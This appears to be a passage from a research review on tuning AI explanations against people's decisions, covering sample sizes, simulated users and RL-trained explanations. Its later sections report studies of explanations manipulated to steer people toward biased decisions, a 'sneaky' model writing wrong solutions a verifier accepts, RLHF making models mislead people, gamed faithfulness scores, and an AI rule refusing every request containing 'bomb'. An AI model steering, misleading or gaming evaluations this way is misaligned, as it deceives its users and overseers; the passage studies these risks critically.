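
To tune on a task instead, the developer has to replace the third step with an experiment. For fraud review, analysts would have to judge a batch of transactions with each version of the explanation so that she could calculate the money lost. Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 transactions per arm. At 67 seconds each, the average with SHAP, that takes about nine hours of staff time, so trying 14 versions would take about 130 hours.

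### Where the gradient stops

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal of this second loop as an expected utility. Let x be the case, y the correct answer, e the explanation, a the user's action and θ the adjustable settings of the explanation method. Then the developer wants to maximise

J(θ) = average over cases (x, y) and explanations e of [sum over actions a of P(a given x, e) × U(a, y)]

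Here U is the utility, and P is the probability that an intended user takes action a after seeing the case and the explanation. If U is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, J is the users' expected accuracy.

Developers usually train neural networks by following a gradient, which gives the effect on the objective of a small change in each setting. If a method computes its explanation smoothly from its settings, the gradient here is

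∂J/∂θ = average over cases of [sum over actions a of U(a, y) × ∂P(a given x, e)/∂e × ∂e/∂θ]

The developer chooses U and can calculate ∂e/∂θ from the method's code, but nobody has a formula for the term between them. That term describes, for example, how much more likely a fraud analyst becomes to reject a sale when the bar for the shipping address gets slightly longer. A faithfulness score doesn't have this problem, because a computer can evaluate every part of it by running the model.

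A developer can sometimes estimate the gradient without this term. If a language model writes the explanations, she can generate several for each case, show them to people, and train the model to make the ones that led to good decisions more likely. This requires a new human decision for every explanation. In the training run by Shu and colleagues, the language model wrote eight explanations for each of 1,130 texts in each of three passes, or about 27,000 in total. The team had needed four months to collect 21,263 decisions from volunteers on a public website, so they trained on a learned model of the user instead.

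### How many decisions a comparison needs

Without a gradient, the developer can still compare two versions and keep the better one. She needs enough decisions to tell a real difference from chance. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (the power). *Statistical primer* gives a formula for the sample size, which at these levels is

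n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of decisions for each version, p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and p̄ is their average. To tell 55% from 60%:

n = [1.96 × √0.489 + 0.842 × √0.488]² ÷ 0.05² = 3.83 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

When the comparison is between 55% and 56%, the numerator hardly changes, but the denominator falls to 0.0001, so n rises to about 38,800. A gain one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many decisions to detect. At a minute per decision, comparing two such versions would occupy the retailer's three fraud analysts full-time for nearly 11 weeks.

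The largest gain available may be only about a point of accuracy. In the second fraud experiment, LIME was the most accurate arm, and it beat the score alone by one point. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 22,500 decisions per arm, and the experiment had 500. Changing one of an explanation's settings will probably affect accuracy even less than adding the explanation did.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. They are not when the same people make many of them, because a careful person tends to be right throughout, and her twentieth decision says less about the explanation than a first decision by someone new. Education researchers have the same problem with students who share a class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* corrects for it by multiplying the sample size by

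design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

For decisions, m is the number that each person makes and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* uses the same correction for 13 measurements of each child. In education, most values of ρ lie between 0 and 0.20. If each person uses only one version and makes 20 decisions, telling 55% from 60% requires:

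| ρ | Design effect | Decisions per version | People per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,530 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 2,990 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 4,450 | 222 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 7,360 | 368 |

Asking each person for more decisions soon adds little information. One person's decisions are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. If ρ is 0.10, the limit is 10. A company with three analysts can avoid much of this problem by having every analyst use every version of the explanation, so that differences in skill cancel out, but then practice and fatigue can distort the comparison.

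*OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the required sample size depends on the task. On a budget of $2,000, the team had 371 lay people judge either credit applications or whether released prisoners would reoffend. On the credit applications, people were right 62.4% of the time with the AI's prediction and 75.8% when they also saw SHAP values. On reoffending, the figures were 54.5% and 57.0%. The team calculated that detecting differences among all six of its conditions would take a sample of 154 for credit and 22,395 for reoffending. These estimates are rough because they treat the differences observed among about 30 people per condition as the true ones. Still, a developer who used the credit sample size for the reoffending task would have almost no chance of detecting a difference.

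### Users and screens that change the result

Users also change while the developer is tuning. If analysts use one version in March and the next in April, they may do better in April because of practice, or worse because they are tired of the study. The fraud analysts may have learned to ignore explanations before they reached the last ones. In a single experiment, researchers can deal with this by randomising the order in which users see the versions. A developer who is tuning can't fully randomise it, because each new version depends on the results of earlier ones.

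The effect of practice on people's accuracy varies. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, accuracy did not detectably change with the number of texts people had judged, though most judged only a few.

How an explanation is displayed can matter as much as the method that produced it. Ma and colleagues showed feature attributions as a bar chart sorted by influence, next to a table that grouped the same features by meaning. They considered using one order for both but did not test it. The best number of features to show can depend on the order, since a list of ten might work well only if users don't have to search the table for each one. Testing four methods, three lengths, two orders, and whether to show the model's confidence would mean 48 combinations, or more than 73,000 decisions at 1,530 per combination. Adjusting one choice at a time requires fewer decisions but can miss the best combination.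 AuditBench's tools for inspecting language models also needed much iteration, but a language model did the investigating and could repeat the test on demand.

### False winners

Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an explanation method, all with a true accuracy of 55%, and collects 500 decisions for each. The results will scatter around 55% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of the 20 will on average be about 59%, so she will see a gain of four points that does not exist. If she instead tests each version against its own control group at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better.

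A developer who compares many versions can set a stricter significance threshold. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a user study of explanations in conversation, lowered its threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125 because it tested several hypotheses. The same correction for 20 comparisons gives 0.0025 and raises the number of decisions needed to detect a five-point gain from 1,530 to about 2,900 per version. Testing the winner again on new people and new cases usually takes less effort and also gives an unbiased estimate of the gain. An automatic score can produce false winners too, but a developer can rescore the winner on thousands of new inputs with almost no effort.

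### Putting people in the loop anyway

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, did tune on people's performance, and kept the number of user studies small by leaving everything else to the computer. They were looking for decision trees that were accurate and also easy to follow. One set of trees predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, and another whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The procedure was:

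1. Train 500 trees for each dataset, accepting only those above an accuracy threshold (95% for mushrooms and 80% for incomes).
2. Give people a quiz on one tree. They follow it to its prediction for each of eight cases, and the result is their average time.
3. Use the times so far to estimate the time for every untested tree, choose the next tree to test, and go back to step 2.

The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar trees take similar times and gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The program subtracts the uncertainty from each estimated time and tests the tree with the lowest result. If one tree is estimated at 20 seconds, give or take 2, and another at 22 seconds, give or take 6, the results are 18 and 16, so the program tests the second tree because it might turn out to be much faster. Ten quizzes were enough to search each collection.

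The participants were machine-learning researchers, seven for the income trees and nine for the mushroom trees. Their times fell over the ten rounds and ended close to the times for the trees that were best by standard proxies, though with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. The program had no access to these proxies, but the team tracked four of them. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, but at one that used the fewest features on the income data. A developer who tuned both models on one of these proxies would probably have got a worse tree for one of the datasets.

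The team ran the search with people only once on each dataset, so chance may explain part of this difference. Their simulations give some independent support, because the tree that was best by one proxy often ranked far down the list by another. The simulations also showed that the team could find better trees by measuring the right quantity on a few cases than by measuring the wrong one accurately.

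Lage and colleagues first hoped to use crowdworkers. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds on another, with standard errors of two to three seconds. With that much variation, detecting a five-second difference would take about 130 people per tree, according to the standard formula for comparing two averages in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*. The team estimated that a full run would cost about $1,000 even at the pilot's sample sizes, and decided against it. Researchers took part instead, and each answered every quiz, so a person's usual speed affected all the trees equally. Practice could also have affected their times, but one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

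This is the most direct evidence that tuning on people can work, but the task was unusually convenient. Following a tree to its prediction is a form of forward simulation, so the measure was a proxy for whatever people would use the trees to do. It was also a time in seconds, which varies by degrees, whereas a fraud decision is either right or wrong and often takes months to confirm. Eight questions per person would provide very little information about fraud losses. Collecting enough user data is difficult even for simpler tasks. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (Liao and Steimle, 2025) tunes the layout of a virtual-reality keyboard, and trains its optimiser on synthetic users first to reduce the data it needs from real ones.

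### Explanation as active learning

In a later formulation, the search takes little effort because it doesn't involve a person. Nguyen and Ghose (2023), in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?*, consider a developer who uses explanations to improve a text classifier. She sees from an explanation that the classifier mistook a sarcastic one-star review for praise, so she finds more sarcastic reviews, has people label them, and retrains the classifier. Nguyen and Ghose point out that this is a form of active learning, in which a training procedure selects which examples people should label next. Here the developer uses the explanations to select the examples, and the task criterion is the accuracy of the retrained classifier.

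They then replace the developer with a formula that finds texts with similar explanations but different predictions, on the theory that the classifier needs more examples to tell such texts apart. Each text's score is the sum of its explanation's similarities to those of all the texts with a different prediction. If the first of three texts has a different prediction from the other two, and its similarities to them are 0.7 and 0.8, it scores 1.5 and the other two score 0.7 and 0.8. The program retrieves unlabelled texts that resemble the high scorers and sends them for labelling. Bayesian optimisation, which Lage and colleagues also used, adjusts the settings of SHAP to reduce the retrained classifier's errors.

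In a first experiment, the classifier started with 100 labelled texts and received 200 more in each round. It learned faster with this selection than with two standard active-learning strategies or random choice. Nguyen and Ghose did not try a version that compared the texts themselves and ignored the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. They also acknowledge that only user studies can establish whether the formula resembles what a developer would do. They have replaced the unknown P in the earlier objective with an assumption. That makes the loop computable, but it finds the settings that suit the formula, and a developer might look for something else.

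### Tuning on a proxy and checking at the end

To limit user testing, a developer could tune on a score that is easy to compute and test only the final version on users. That test would at least let her catch an explanation that doesn't help before she releases it. If the result is disappointing, though, she won't know which setting to change, and the search may already have discarded the best version, as any screening by formula can. The search will also favour any version that scores well for the wrong reasons.

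Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a faithfulness score can rise sharply even when the explanations stay the same. They gave a film-review classifier an extra component that detects whether words have been removed from a review. If the highlighted words are missing, the component sets the confidence in the original answer to zero. This raises comprehensiveness, which measures how much that confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. One method's score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for whole reviews did not change. Highlights chosen at random scored 0.65 with the component, while the best real method scored 0.38 without it.

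Hsia and colleagues deliberately gamed the score by changing the model. Someone who tunes only the settings of SHAP has less room to go wrong, but the score is still a poor target for optimisation because it can rise this far while users see exactly the same explanations.

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect on a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and pick out sentences from Wikipedia as their explanation. The leaderboard ranks systems by how well their answers and chosen sentences match those of human annotators. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones. The automatic scores for answers correlated with people's ratings of answer correctness. None of the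 scores for explanations matched any particular human rating in this way, and most of the correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5.

The team then measured the correlation between leaderboard score and human ratings among systems submitted within 12 months of each other, moving this window forward in time. The correlation was moderately positive at first, then declined and in some cases became negative. Goodhart's law predicts such a decline, but the study had only ten real systems, so each window contained very few. The correlation could also have declined without anyone exploiting the score. If later systems all had similar scores, small differences between them would be mostly noise, which would lower the correlation. The study also used human ratings, which can fail to reflect performance. Schuff and colleagues conclude that evaluation should always include people, even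 when a proxy has passed a validity test.

### When a proxy is good enough

As a rule of thumb, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) treats automatic scores as having limited practical use if their correlation with people's judgements is below 0.30. Whether a correlation below 0.30 is too low to be useful depends on what the developer could learn from users with the same effort.

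Suppose she has 20 versions whose true accuracies are spread around 55% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If she knew the true accuracies, picking the best version would gain her 3.7 points over an average one. If she picks using a proxy instead, her expected gain is 3.7 points multiplied by the proxy's correlation with true accuracy, assuming both are normally distributed. The same calculation applies to a small user test, because its results are also imperfectly correlated with true accuracy.

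| How she picks the version | Correlation with true accuracy | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy at the rule-of-thumb threshold | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| User test, 60 independent decisions per version | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| User test, 500 independent decisions per version | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.00 | 3.7 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.30 can replace about 1,200 user decisions here, which matters to a hospital but makes little difference to a popular website. The table also shows that a developer who only wants to choose a version needs fewer decisions than the earlier sample-size arithmetic suggested. A test with 500 decisions per version can bring most of the available gain, even though few of its comparisons would be significant. She needs the large sample only to show that the final version works. But the gain depends on how much the versions really differ. If their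 true accuracies varied by half a point instead of two, the same 10,000 decisions would gain her about 0.2 points.

For most scores, nobody knows the correlation with task results, and for deletion scores it appears weak. A developer who wants to use a proxy can first measure the correlation by scoring a varied set of versions and testing them on users. She should repeat this with the versions the search produces, because a correlation among ordinary explanations may not hold for tuned ones. This applies even to a proxy learned from people's decisions. Shu and colleagues' learned model of the user predicted 71.2% accuracy for the explanations tuned on it, but people reached 63.7%.

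## Training explanations on a model of the user

A developer who can't calculate how people will react to an explanation can try to learn this from data. She records the decisions people make when given various explanations, trains a neural network to predict those decisions, and adjusts the explanation method until the network predicts good decisions. This simulated user either provides the gradient that real users can't or replaces the thousands of human responses that training would otherwise need. Because the network only estimates how people will react, she still has to test the tuned explanations on people.

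The agents Chen and colleagues used to screen explanation methods are simulated users too, but they learned to give correct answers. A simulated user for training explanations has to give the answers people would give, including wrong ones.

### Alternating between people and a simulated user

Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, trained a network to present data in whatever form helped people decide well. Their procedure repeats three steps:

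1. Show people some cases as the network currently presents them, and record their decisions.
2. Fit the simulated user to these decisions.
3. Hold the simulated user fixed, and adjust the network until the simulated user decides better.

The simulated user only has to be accurate for presentations close to the current ones, because new decisions correct it in the next round.

In one experiment, 12 computer science students looked at 3D clouds of points. Each cloud formed an X or an O when seen from the right direction and looked like noise from most others. The network chose the viewing direction. The students' accuracy rose from 68% in the first round of the test to 91% in the fifth, although nobody told them which answers were correct. A computer could classify the points perfectly from some views that people couldn't read, so an ideal reasoner would have gained nothing from a better view.

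In a larger experiment, crowdworkers made about 6,000 decisions on LendingClub loans. The network turned each application into the facial expression of an avatar, which appeared next to the main facts about the loan. Participants knew that the face represented a computer assistant and not the applicant. After six rounds, people with the avatar judged 69% of the loans correctly, compared with 57.5% for people who had only the facts. People who saw a model's predicted probability instead of a face did about as well, and the model alone was right 73% of the time.

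An avatar that smiles for good loans and frowns for bad ones would only tell people whether to approve or reject. Hilgard and colleagues tested for this by swapping faces among applications for which the simulated user predicted the same decision. Accuracy fell, so the faces conveyed more than "approve" or "reject". Accuracy would also have fallen if the faces had conveyed only how likely repayment was. However, no single feature of the face explained more than 36% of the variation in people's decisions, while the numerical prediction explained 73% among those who saw it.

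### Explanations that teach another model

A second line of work replaces the user with a "student" model that learns to predict the outputs of the model being explained. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, score an explanation method by how much more accurately the student predicts after training with the explanations than after training without them. The student can't see explanations during the test, because they could reveal the answer. For example, a useless method might highlight the opening words of a film review if the model's output is "positive" and the words after them if it is "negative". A student that saw these highlights could predict every output without learning anything about the model. With explanations hidden during the test, a student trained with such highlights on 1,000 reviews scored 82.8%, well below the 91.5% of a student trained without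 explanations.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) turned this score into a training objective in *Learning to Scaffold*. After each step of the student's training, their program calculates how a small change in the explanations would have affected the student's predictions on other texts, and adjusts the explanations accordingly. With 500 film reviews to learn from, the student matched the original model's output 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best of the five standard methods, and 91.5% with the trained explanations.

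Neither team showed that people benefit from explanations as the student models do. Pruthi and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers to study film reviews with highlighted words and then guess the model's output on new reviews. The groups scored 68% with LIME, 69% with highlights from the model's attention (the method that had helped the students most), and 75% with random highlights, but the differences were not significant. Fernandes and colleagues asked three volunteers which heatmaps best matched how they would explain a decision themselves, which is a test of plausibility. The student models also learn differently from people, who can ignore highlights, because their training pushes them to attend to the same words as the explanation.

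Fernandes and colleagues mention that some earlier explainers learned to highlight only punctuation or very common words as a code for the answer. These explainers were trained directly on how well a student model predicted when it could see the explanation. Any training that rewards an explanation for producing the right answer allows this shortcut, even when the simulated user has learned from people.

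### From 21,263 decisions to a reward

Shu and colleagues trained a language model to write explanations in sentences. In their main task, people read a short social-media post and say whether a person or an AI wrote it. The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one of about the same length from the summary, for a total of 4,520 texts. The researchers used 60% of the texts to study people's decisions, 25% to train the model to write explanations, and 15% for the final test.

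For the texts in the 60% portion, three commercial models wrote explanations as lists of two to six hints that began with "Look for". The explanations were not allowed to state a verdict. The team kept two explanations per text and collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people, about four per explanation. People were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI texts.

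To build the simulated user, the team gave each text and explanation to Qwen 3.6, an open language model, and recorded its internal activity. They trained five small networks to predict from this activity how likely a person was to answer "AI", and used the average of the five as the simulated user's prediction. They did not retrain Qwen itself at this stage because they had too few decisions to do so safely.

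The usual measure of error for such predictions is log loss, where lower is better. On new texts, the simulated user's log loss was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for a version given the texts without the explanations. People answered "human" about 60% of the time, so always predicting a 60% chance of "human" would also score about 0.67. The explanations therefore helped considerably in predicting people's answers, while the text alone was almost no help, at least for these networks.

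In the training itself, the simulated user scores the explanations that Qwen writes, and the program makes the better ones more likely. Shu and colleagues call the whole method HD-RL. The reward for an explanation, including two penalties, amounts to

reward = log q − 0.04 × drift − 0.001 × length

Here q is the simulated user's probability of giving the correct answer. Drift measures how far the trained model's explanations have moved from what the original Qwen would write (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and penalising it discourages odd wording that happens to raise q. Length is measured in tokens, and an extra 100 tokens carries a penalty of 0.1, equivalent to a fall in q from 60% to 54%.

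The logarithm makes training concentrate on texts where people are likely to go wrong. Raising q from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, but raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12. As a result, a style of explanation can have higher average accuracy than another but earn a lower average reward. Suppose one style gives a q of 95% on half the texts and 35% on the rest, while another gives 60% on all of them. The first has higher average accuracy (65% against 60%) but a lower average reward (−0.55 against −0.51). Shu and colleagues did not compare the logarithm with a reward based directly on accuracy.

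### What the trained explanations achieved

In the final test, 1,277 new participants made 14,789 decisions. The researchers assigned each person to one of seven conditions and estimated accuracy with a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between texts.

| Explanation shown with the text | All texts | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
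| From the untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| From the untrained model, prompted with examples that had helped or misled people | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Trained on people's preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Trained to get the model's own verdict right | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Trained on a language model's decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Trained on people's decisions (HD-RL) | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

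HD-RL beat the next best condition by 8.6 percentage points, far more than would be expected by chance. Most of this advantage came from the AI texts. The other explanations mainly helped people recognise human texts, and none raised accuracy on AI texts above 50%.

The website did not host all seven conditions at the same time, which weakened the randomisation, and visitors could stop whenever they liked. Some of the differences between conditions may therefore reflect who visited and who stayed. This probably can't explain HD-RL's lead. People without explanations scored about 50%, so it is unlikely that one group was naturally much better than another.

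The preference-trained condition most directly tests whether developers can substitute ratings for decisions. The team collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations and trained Qwen to write the kind that people preferred. People chose the new explanations over untuned ones 62.2% of the time, but those who used them scored only 54.0%. The condition had too few decisions (1,010) to reliably distinguish that score from the score with no explanation.

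The preferences contained little information about which explanations would help. When one explanation of an AI-written text suggested an AI author and the other a human author, people preferred the correct one 50.8% of the time. But they tended to prefer an explanation that was more than 50 words longer than the other.

Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with short speeches from the US Congress, asking people whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They trained a new simulated user on 11,615 decisions. In a test with 480 people, accuracy was 61.7% with HD-RL, 51.2% with explanations from a model prompted with helpful and misleading examples, and 50.7% with the speech alone. The gain of about 10 points over prompting suggests that the method isn't limited to spotting AI text. The team did not try preference training or a language model's decisions on this task.

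### How closely the simulated user resembled people

Training depends on the simulated user's ability to tell which of two explanations for the same text is better. Shu and colleagues compared its predictions with people's actual accuracy and found that it ranked 64.1% of pairs of explanations correctly, counting ties as half. It ranked 72.4% correctly among pairs where people's accuracy with the two explanations differed by at least 25 percentage points.

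These figures look low, but the comparison is noisy because each explanation had only about four decisions. Suppose people are right 60% of the time with one explanation and 40% with another. With four decisions for each, the better explanation scores higher only about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, so even a perfect simulated user would appear wrong on about 29% of such pairs. Across thousands of training examples, even a weak signal can be enough to improve the explanations.

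The simulated user was less reliable for the explanations it had helped to train, where its prediction was 7.5 points too high. Its prediction was almost exactly right for explanations trained on a language model's decisions, about 6 points too low for verdict-trained explanations, and about 3 points too low for preference-trained ones. One would expect this pattern if training exploited the simulated user's mistakes as well as producing real improvements. Hilgard and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting new decisions in every round, whereas Shu and colleagues fitted their simulated user once.

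Collecting decisions from people is slow, so the team also tried using Qwen in place of the participants. With the same untuned explanations, Qwen was right 76.4% of the time, while people were near chance. The researchers suspect that Qwen could already recognise AI text without the explanations. They fitted a second simulated user to 21,263 of Qwen's decisions. It predicted those decisions very well, with a log loss of 0.15, but this is no evidence that Qwen decides as people do. With explanations trained on this simulated user, people were right only 55.2% of the time.

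A model can be a better stand-in for the user if it has similar weaknesses. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model to write solutions to school maths problems that were correct and that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept. As the solutions became easier for the verifier to check, they also became easier for people with limited time to check. The verifier was deliberately less capable than the model it checked and had to judge the written solution, whereas Qwen could often find the answer by itself.

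### Clues or disguised verdicts

Shu and colleagues left the model's verdict out of all seven conditions because people might anchor on it instead of reading the text. But a hint can suggest a verdict without stating one. In one of their examples, an AI-written post asking for help with a university project includes the sentence "I'm not looking for someone to do the project for me". The HD-RL explanation calls this a "carefully balanced" disclaimer, which makes it sound artificial. The preference-trained explanation treats the same sentence as a sign of a genuine student. Readers may respond to the description more than to the sentence itself.

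To study this, the team asked GPT-5.4 to read explanations without the texts and say which author they suggested. For AI texts, 81.4% of the HD-RL explanations suggested an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other method. In the original data, people recognised an AI text 65.3% of the time when the explanation suggested an AI author and 37.3% of the time when it suggested a human one. If these rates also applied to the HD-RL explanations, accuracy on AI texts would be

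0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% ≈ 60.1%

People actually reached 60.8%, so the direction of the hints can explain almost all of their accuracy on AI texts, even if HD-RL found no better clues. A hint may still persuade partly because it points to something real, so the match doesn't prove that the clues are empty. Some hints plainly do point to something real, such as one that points out a grammatical mistake in a human-written post. The original explanations also came from other models, so the rates may not carry over exactly.

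A condition that showed participants only the model's verdict would help to settle the question. The model that Shu and colleagues trained to get its own verdict right was correct on 85.6% of the test texts, but participants never saw these verdicts. If people had accepted about 70% of the verdicts at random and reversed the rest, they would have scored 64%, the same as with HD-RL. A one-word verdict might therefore have worked as well as a trained list of hints, and it would have been more honest, because people who see a verdict know they are receiving advice.

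The reward can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it depends only on whether the simulated user answers correctly. Hints can score well without describing what the model relied on or teaching readers anything they could use on the next post. Computing the reward also requires a correct answer for every training text. Fraud teams get these answers late, and auditors looking for a hidden aim may never get them.

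Both tasks had only two possible answers, which makes hinting easy. An explanation that had to lead a radiologist to one of hundreds of diagnoses would need to convey much more information, although it could still hint at the name of one disease. People were also near chance without help, so they had little knowledge of their own for a hint to override. A professional who already decides well has more to lose from following a hint when the model is wrong.

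### Steering people with altered explanations

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a simulated user to push people towards chosen decisions. People predicted someone's income, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, or judged whether a text was politically biased or toxic. Each time, they saw an AI's recommendation and a feature attribution.

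The researchers first recorded decisions by 272 people and fitted a small network for each task to predict those decisions from the case, the recommendation and the attribution. The networks' accuracy ranged from 65% to 79%. For each new case, the researchers then chose a target decision, started with random attribution numbers, and adjusted them along the gradient until the network predicted that decision. They never queried the AI model whose recommendation the numbers were supposed to explain. The only constraint was that the sum of the numbers had to have the same sign as the recommendation.

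This constraint allows almost any list of scores. For the loan applicant with a credit score of 580, the only feature that SHAP counted in her favour was the length of her employment. A list that gave that feature −0.9 and each of the other three +0.2 would attribute the rejection to her length of employment, but it would still meet the constraint because its total is negative.

Li and Yin tried both harmful and helpful targets. A harmful target might be "high income" for every man and "low income" for every woman, or "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not" for every white one. Compared with people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations of the same recommendations, people who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions about income and reoffending, measured by the difference in false positive rates between groups. In the political bias task, the difference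 in false negative rates was also significantly larger.

For the helpful targets, the researchers combined the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgements to get a more accurate answer, and steered people towards it. Accuracy improved significantly in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. No group saw only the combined answer, so here too a plain recommendation might have worked as well.

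In both experiments, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones, so a developer could not have detected the manipulation from these ratings. An accuracy test would have favoured the explanations with helpful targets, even though they were not based on the AI's reasoning. Hilgard and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own method, since the goals of a system that optimises people's decisions may conflict with those of its users.

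### Telling informing from steering

An explanation informs a user if it helps her work out which answer is right. It steers her if it moves her towards an answer someone else has chosen, whether or not it is right. Many explanations do some of both. When the chosen answers are mostly correct, steering raises accuracy too, so we can't tell the two apart from an average score.

Suppose a model's answers are right 80% of the time. One group of users accepts 75% of the answers regardless of whether they are right, while another correctly judges 65% of them.

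| Users | Accuracy when the model is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall | Overall if the model is right only half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 75% | 25% | 65% | 50% |
| Informed | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Analysing the model's mistakes separately, as with the beer reviews and exam questions, would distinguish the groups if the test included enough mistakes.

The data from Shu and colleagues allow a rough check of this kind. With the original explanations for AI texts, people followed the suggested author 65.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 62.7% of the time when it was wrong, so there is little sign that they could recognise bad hints. The comparison is imperfect because people without explanations also called more than half of the AI texts human, so some would have made the same mistake without the hint.

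Sometimes the evaluator has to create the wrong cases. Kirchner and colleagues also trained their model in a "sneaky" role, which rewarded it for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. As training went on, people became better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at checking the sneaky ones. An evaluator who tested only the helpful role would have missed the decline.

The damage can also be unintentional. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that standard training on human preferences made a model's answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

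HD-RL also needs a prediction-only arm because its explanations may convey a verdict even though they never state one. A shuffled condition like Hilgard and colleagues' would also help. Evaluators could remove the quotations from the hints and swap the hints between texts by the same kind of author. If people did just as well with the swapped hints, they would be responding to the verdict the hints suggest rather than to evidence in the text.

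As a safeguard, developers can also make the reward depend on faithfulness. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a language model to write reasoning from which another model, the simulator, can predict its behaviour. For example, they might add to a question the claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what the model would answer without that claim. If the claim changed the model's answer, the reasoning earns a reward only if it helps the simulator predict that the answer would differ. A second simulator, which sees the answer but not the reasoning, provides a baseline. The reward gives different weights to reasoning that helps the first simulator and reasoning that misleads it, relative to this baseline.

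This training improved the detection of such influences by 35 percentage points. It added only 2 points for more general changes to the question, and it did not carry over to lines that argued against an answer instead of for one. The simulators were language models, so people might not gain as much from the reasoning.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the same standard to a model's explanations of itself and shows that an explanation can meet it even when the behaviour isn't sensible. For example, refusing every request that contains the word "bomb" is a poor policy, but an accurate explanation of that rule lets an auditor predict when the model will refuse too much or too little.

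For HD-RL, a developer could test whether each hint identifies something that affects the model's own verdict. If an explanation cites the disclaimer in the student's post, removing the disclaimer should make the model less confident that an AI wrote the post. The training could then maximise people's predicted accuracy using only explanations that pass this test. The test would have to be much stricter than Li and Yin's constraint, and the developer would need to check that the training had not produced misleading hints that still pass.

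A faithful explanation can still steer the user if it is selective. For example, it might give a loan officer three true reasons to reject an applicant but omit two equally important reasons to approve her, which may lead the officer to accept a mistaken rejection. Evaluators would still need to test faithful explanations on cases where the model was wrong.

These safeguards only restrain developers who want to inform their users. Li and Yin built their simulated users from only about 4,000 recorded decisions, without access to the AI model. They argue that organisations should protect such records from people who would use them to manipulate others.
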